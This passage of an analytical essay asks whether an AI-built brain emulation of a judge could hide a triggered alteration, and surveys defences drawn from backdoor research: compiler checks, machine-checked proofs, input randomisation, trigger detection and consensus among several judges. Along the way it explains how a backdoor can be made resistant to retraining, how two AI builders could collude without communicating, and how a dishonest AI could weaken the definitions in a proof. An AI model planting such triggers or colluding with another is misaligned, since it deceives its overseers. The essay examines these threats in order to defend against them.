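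For the judge, the examiners could compile P with two compilers that have no common history and check that both versions build the same emulation. Wheeler suggests using a compiler much older than the program under test, since it is unlikely to contain a trigger for that program. This is especially useful when the builder is an AI, because the examiners could use a compiler archived before capable AI existed. Wheeler warns that an attacker could have changed a downloaded copy, so he prefers protected original media. The examiners would need to take the same care with the operating system and chips, where an attacker could also hide a change.

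Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a claim that it is free of Trojan horses. The judge's examiners are looking for a method that doesn't depend on that trust.

### Two builders and one scan

Suppose two AIs from rival companies each build the judge from the same scan. If the results agree, what that proves depends on whether the AIs followed the same procedure.

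If both builders follow P with the same r, their files should be identical. A difference proves that at least one of them made a mistake or cheated, and a referee can find out which. An altered judge would pass only if both builders made exactly the same alteration.

If each builder uses its own methods, the two emulations will differ in billions of parameters even if both builders are honest. The examiners can then compare only how the two judges behave, and they will see no difference until a session contains the trigger. The examiners could appoint both judges and let them vote, but this would only limit the damage one judge could do.

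Knight and Leveson (1986) found that separately written programs tend to fail together, so the work of builders that work separately may also fail together. Their test inputs represented the unusual events of about twenty years of use. Wheeler suggests that some parts of a specification may be hard, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

Suppose each AI has a 1% chance of altering the judge. If the chances are independent, both alter her once in 10,000 builds. If the second AI alters her in half the cases where the first does, both alter her once in 200 builds, which is 50 times as often.

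Wheeler argues that the experiment doesn't undermine double-compiling. Knight and Leveson wanted programs to agree on every permitted input, whereas double-compiling uses only one set of inputs, and two compilers are very unlikely to contain the same elaborate hidden change by accident. Much of this argument also applies to two builders that follow P exactly, since they too have one scan and one correct answer. The argument doesn't help if the builders have to interpret P, because two AIs that learned neuroscience from the same papers could easily share a wrong belief about serotonin.

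It also assumes that the builders don't collude. Two copies of the same AI might be able to collude without communicating. If each decided that the judge should be loyal to AIs, each could derive the same secret phrase from the scan, for example by hashing the first image, and install the same trigger. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to choose builders with different developers, training data and hardware, and to include a slow, human-written builder to recheck small pieces of the work.

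### Proofs written by an AI

A fast program for building the judge might be too long for anyone to read, and an AI may well have written it. The examiners could ask the AI for a mathematical proof that the program does what P requires. They wouldn't need to follow the proof themselves, because a proof assistant such as Lean has a small core program, called its kernel, that checks every logical step. The proof can therefore be any length, and the examiners don't have to trust its author.

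AI can now write extremely long proofs of this kind. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would need about six years to read them. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel checked every step. Nine days after the first announcement, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* added some 16 million lines covering a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

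The work also revealed errors that human readers had missed. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof, the most serious of them in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. An AI that had to prove its program correct might similarly expose gaps in what humans had written into P.

But someone has to state what the AI must prove. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what a finite simple group is, and they can check that the Lean definition matches. Nobody has a definition of "this is still the same judge" that a computer could use. The examiners could at least ask for proofs of narrower statements:

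- Every simulated neuron and synapse corresponds to one in the reconstructed wiring, and there are no others.
- Every parameter follows from the scan, the recordings or the outside random numbers by a stated rule.
- The simulator solves the published equations to within a stated error and stores nothing that the equations don't mention.
- The emulation receives only its simulated senses and body signals, and no code outside the brain can change its parameters.

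Together these checks would exclude code that waits for a date, code that rewrites her values when no court can overrule her, and, if the wiring was right, neurons added to check a digital signature. They wouldn't exclude a bad equation, because an AI can prove that its program follows P perfectly even if P contains a false rule for how stress affects serotonin.

The examiners must also read the statements closely, because a dishonest AI would do better to weaken a definition than to attempt a false proof. If the AI helped write the definition of "corresponds" in the first statement, it could word it so that an emulation with an extra circuit still qualified.

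### The scan, the procedure and the builder's judgement

If these checks succeed, examiners no longer have to inspect the judge's parameters, but they still have to examine P and s.

None of these methods would detect a false scan. Two honest builders working from it would produce the same altered judge, and every proof would be valid. If somebody kept the tissue, a second scan could expose edited images, but it would miss any damage done before or during cutting.

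Humans might be unable to evaluate P itself. To trace neurons, P would have to include something like today's neural networks, which have learned from examples what a cell membrane looks like. No formal statement defines a synapse in terms of pixels, so P could only specify running a particular network, with all its parameters, and accepting its output. That network could contain its own backdoor that makes it misread certain connections whenever its input contains a pattern found in the judge's brain, and auditors who reran P would get the same misreading.

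The examiners would therefore have to check how the tracing network was trained, and Gensyn's methods might let them. They could confirm that the trainer used only the published data but would still have to judge whether the data were sound. The poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest that very little bad data might be enough to plant a trigger. Donaghy and colleagues similarly say that an audit lets auditors establish what went into a model but doesn't remove its biases.

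The builder's judgement is even harder to check. Goldwasser and colleagues note that proofs of computation suit a customer who knows the procedure and is only buying computing power. They consider it much harder to check a provider who also contributes expertise, and they leave that case open. Emulating a human would probably require a great deal of expertise, because someone has to decide what to do about a torn section, a patch of poorly preserved tissue, or a kind of cell that nobody has described before.

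Even small decisions could give the builder a lot of control over the result, because 100 choices between two defensible options would let it select from about 10^30 different judges. If the options are equally good, the examiners could choose using the outside random numbers. Otherwise, the builder could publish its reasons and let a rival AI argue for the alternative, though humans might not be able to tell which AI was right.

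Another safeguard would be to require the builder to write its expertise down as general rules before it learns whose brain it will process. The builder could then no longer design a change around this judge, her rulings or her rivals, but it could still include a learning rule that slowly made anyone with unchecked power fonder of the builder. Such a rule would affect everyone who used P, which is worse than altering one judge. However, many more people would have reason to study it, and examiners could look for its effects in any emulation that agreed to take part. Examiners might still accept the rule if they didn't know how power changes an ordinary brain.

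## Can a hidden alteration be made harmless without being found?

The ninth step of the argument is that giving the judge unchecked power is unsafe if nobody can rule out an alteration. This assumes that people must find an alteration before they can deal with it. But handwashing removes germs without anyone having to look for them, and does no harm if there are none. The cryptographer Or Zamir suggested this comparison for backdoors, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that something similar is possible for some models.

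### Asking other questions instead

Suppose a client pays an outside firm for a program that multiplies any whole number from 0 to 99 by a fixed number and keeps the last two digits of the result. The fixed number is 7, but the client doesn't know that. The firm has made the program give a wrong answer for 42, the input the client cares about, and right answers for the other 99.

Instead of asking about 42, the client picks a random number, say 15, and asks about 15 and 27, which add up to 42. The program returns 5 (from 105) and 89 (from 189). Their sum is 94, which is correct, because 7 × 42 is 294. This works because a linear function f satisfies

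f(x) = f(u) + f(x − u)

for every u. If u is random, each question taken alone is equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, so each has only a 1% chance of being the corrupted one. The sum is therefore right 98% of the time. If the client repeats this 11 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of a wrong result is less than one in 30 million. The client never has to learn which input the firm corrupted, or whether it corrupted any.

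Computer scientists developed this trick in the 1980s to correct faulty programs. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to models whose inputs are lists of real numbers, where x − u might fall outside the permitted range. They choose two random points on a straight line through x so that each point, taken alone, is spread evenly over the permitted inputs. A linear function changes at a constant rate along any line, so its values at the two points give its value at x. They repeat this and take the median of the results.

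Their method has three conditions:

- The model must be very nearly right on most ordinary inputs. The client can check this with a small sample.
- The correct answers must be close to a linear function, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a known range. The client has to assume this or know it already.
- The client must be able to put questions of her choice to the model. She doesn't need its code or parameters.

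The method loses precision. If each input is a list of 100 numbers, an answer accurate to within 1 unit requires a model accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. A dishonest maker can still choose where in that 1-unit margin the answer falls. A refined version removes this bias on average, but it needs some correctly labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomials by using more points on the line, but the loss of precision grows steeply with the polynomial's degree. For some yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model.

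Nobody knows an equation of this kind for a person's values. Examiners could ask copies of the judge about unpaid rent, a disputed will and a stolen bicycle, but they have no rule for working out from those rulings how she would decide a case that threatened her own power. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the correct answers have no structure, a model's answers to other questions don't help with a new one, and the client might as well train a new model. A person's values surely have some structure, since the children at Mischel and Shoda's camp were partly predictable. But the method needs a relation that holds almost exactly, and correlations below 0.5 are much too weak for that.

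Rewording the case wouldn't help, because the judge could still tell from every version that nobody can overrule her. The trick could protect a simple calculation, such as damages that rise in proportion to lost earnings, but that doesn't require a judge. Even where it works, it recovers the right answers but leaves the alteration in place.

### Blurring the input

The bank's dishonest customers got their loans approved by changing the last few digits of the amount. If the bank runs the model many times, adding or subtracting a different random amount up to $500 each time, and averages the results, those digits stop mattering. In their 2022 paper on planting backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such averaging gives nearly the same answer to any two inputs that are much closer together than the width of the noise. The proof holds whether or not the model has a backdoor. The averaged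 model stays accurate if the correct answers change smoothly with the input, but becomes less accurate as the noise grows.

The bank has to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A maker who knows how much noise the bank adds can make the trigger survive it by using a larger change or an error-correcting code. The 2024 paper also points out that a maker targeting one particular input can corrupt all the inputs around it, so that the average is wrong too, while the model's overall accuracy hardly falls.

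For the judge, the equivalent would be a program that rewords every document before she reads it. This would probably remove a signature hidden in the exact wording, along with most secret phrases. But it wouldn't block triggers such as her age or a simulated hormone, and she would still learn from an accurate paraphrase that a law had put her beyond appeal. She would also never read a friend's letter or a witness's statement in its original words, which would make her a worse judge. The alteration would remain, and she would be safe only while the program kept the trigger from her.

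### Training the alteration away

Examiners could try to train the alteration out of her. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive ordinary safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that further training could erase an AI agent's backdoor, leave part or all of it, or reroute it. Examiners who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell which of these had happened.

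Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on a set of examples. If no example contains the trigger, an altered model makes no more errors on them than a faithful one, so removing the alteration would not reduce its errors. Training may still weaken the alteration as a side effect.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a maker can prevent further training from removing a hidden alteration. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how much the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then adjusts the parameters accordingly. The maker puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Moving any one parameter can change the output of at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The calculated effect is therefore zero for every parameter, so training leaves them all unchanged. The new network gives the same answers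 as the old one and is about three times the size.

A builder would need to protect only the part they had added. Tripling the whole brain would be easy to spot and would leave it unable to learn from experience. Signature checks mostly resist this kind of training even without protection, because they reject every training example and small changes to their parameters don't make them accept one.

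Even if training could remove the alteration, examiners would have to decide what to train the judge towards. The original's past rulings can't guide them, because the altered judge already matches those. Examiners could stage scenes in which she has unchecked power and train her to respect the law. But nobody knows what the original would have done in those scenes, so they would be training her towards their own idea of a good judge. This might make her safer, but it would change the person they meant to preserve. If the builder had been honest, the examiners would be the first people to tamper with her values.

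### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Even if examiners can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, they might be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers yes or no, from an agreed class of functions.
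2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. She can read the function's complete description.

The attacker can't choose the trigger itself, because it could then pick two functions so alike that nobody could say which was the original.

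The defender wins by working out what a more ordinary function would answer. If ε is one in a million, she draws 200,000 random inputs and records the suspect function's answers. The sample has about an 82% chance of containing no altered input. She uses it to predict the answer to the input in front of her, repeats this with new samples, and takes a vote among the predictions. If the result differs from the function's answer, she flags the input.

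Her chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the proof gives her at least about a 98.5% chance of being right. To be nearly certain of winning, she needs ε to be much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

So the rarity that makes a trigger hard to find by testing helps this defender. But the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with the number of its parameters. If an emulated brain had a VC dimension of 100 trillion, ε would have to be far below one in 100 trillion. A trigger that requires a 128-bit secret is easily that rare, but one that depends on a social situation probably isn't.

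This strategy also takes an impractical amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees, the defence is faster than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and if the inputs are strings of random bits, each question splits them in half. An answer that takes 20 questions therefore applies to about one input in a million. An alteration that affects almost no inputs usually has to be at the end of a long chain, so the defender counts the questions and flags any input that takes too many. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 gets as far as 20 questions, so she rarely raises a false alarm.

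For programs in general, no fast defence can do noticeably better than guessing at recognising the trigger. The proof assumes one-way functions and obfuscation, the scrambling of programs. A defender who had the secret key used to build the original function could easily recognise the trigger, which is another reason to want records of how the builder worked.

By analogy with the trees, a monitor for the judge could look for decisions that depend on circuits she rarely uses. Christiano and colleagues hope for more defences of this kind, but they also present Thomas Read's counterexample. In it, a logical formula is altered for a single input, yet every part of the formula still receives only common combinations of signals. Innocent events could also set off the monitor, since a first bereavement presumably involves circuits she rarely uses. The theorems also assume that the trigger is random,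 whereas the judge's builder would choose it.

Blocking the triggers that a monitor recognises might not be enough. Kaneko notes that if the builder's rule allows many triggers, an attacker can make a new one each time a defender blocks one. The judge would also lose all privacy of thought, because the monitor would have to read her brain activity at every decision. The monitor's alarms would make no difference unless it had the authority to stop her, in which case her power would no longer be unchecked.

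### Keeping her within the tested conditions

The examiners could leave the alteration in place and keep the judge away from whatever sets it off. Suppose she has passed 3 million random sessions, so they can be 95% confident that the trigger occurs in fewer than one in a million sessions. If all her real cases come from the same mix as the test sessions and she decides 1,000 a year for forty years, the chance that she ever meets the trigger is at most about 4%.

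This holds only if she also stays as she was during the tests, so her operators would have to restore the same saved state before every case. That would stop triggers that depend on her age or on long exhaustion. It would also stop her original trigger, because she would never hold unchecked power. It wouldn't stop an accomplice from triggering her with a secret phrase in a case file, because that file would not come from the mix of cases used in the tests.

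This measure leaves her values unchanged but restricts her freedom more than any other. She would forget each case as soon as she had decided it, and she could never learn anything or make a friend. A milder rule, which also leaves her values unchanged, would let her grow older, but only up to an age that many test copies had already reached without trouble.

### Several judges who must agree

If several AIs each built the judge, the court could act only when the emulations agreed. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a rule of this kind for AI models. Someone first decides how many of the k models to count on as safe, and calls this number s. The procedure then draws an output from a randomly chosen model and calculates how likely each model was to produce it. It accepts the output with probability

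(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

The algorithm abstains if it has accepted no output after R attempts. The probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average probability for the safest s models. This bound holds even if nobody knows which models those are or has defined "harmful" in advance.

Suppose three emulated judges, one of them altered, are deciding whether to postpone a case that could shorten their terms. The two faithful judges would each postpone it 1% of the time, and the altered judge would always postpone it. If the court picked a judge at random, it would postpone the case 34% of the time. With s = 2, the rule accepts a proposal to postpone with probability 0.01/0.34, or about 3%, and a proposal to go ahead with probability 0.495/0.66, or 75%. With up to five attempts, the court postpones the case about 1.9% of the time,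 goes ahead 95% of the time and abstains 3% of the time.

For a single yes-or-no decision, a majority vote would work at least as well. The rule is more useful for long texts, because two honest models almost never produce the same words. Examiners can calculate how likely a language model was to write a given text, but nobody could calculate this for an emulated person. The examiners could still run each judge many times to estimate how likely she was to reach a given verdict.

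Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the rule abstains most of the time. Faithful emulations of one person should overlap much more. Under the theory, abstaining is safe, but here it would delay the hearing, as the altered judge wants. The court would need a better default, such as passing the case to human judges.

Agreement protects against every kind of trigger, including secret phrases and internal states, as long as at least s of the emulations stay faithful when the trigger occurs. To defeat this in the example, a builder would have to get the same alteration into two of the three judges, so the protection depends on whether separate builders fail independently. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds a step that excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task. If two of the judges shared an alteration, such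 a step could exclude the faithful one.

None of the three judges could act alone or change her mind before the others did. Different experiences would also make them diverge, even without any alteration, so the court would have to keep their lives similar or accept more abstentions. But if most of them were faithful to the original, the court's decisions would be close to the ones the original would have made, although the altered judge would remain altered.

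### Limiting her powers

Human institutions mostly rely on giving nobody unchecked power. If a higher court can overrule the emulated judge and a parliament can remove her, and she believes this, the condition that triggers her alteration is never met. Other triggers could still change her values, but people could reverse her rulings once they noticed something wrong, which might take years if the bias were slight. She would lose little freedom as a judge, because the original judge accepted the same limits for thirty years.

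Limiting her powers means accepting the ninth step, that she shouldn't have unchecked power. Refuting it would require a way to remove her alteration, or to correct all her decisions without being able to overrule her. The trick with random questions does this for linear functions, but nobody has a version for people.

Many people who want to be uploaded hope to outlive their bodies and have no interest in power. A law forbidding all emulations to command an army or make thousands of copies of themselves would hardly affect most of them. Daily resets, monitoring of their thoughts and retraining of their values would be much harder to justify. If one emulation in a hundred were altered, these measures would also restrict the ninety-nine faithful ones.
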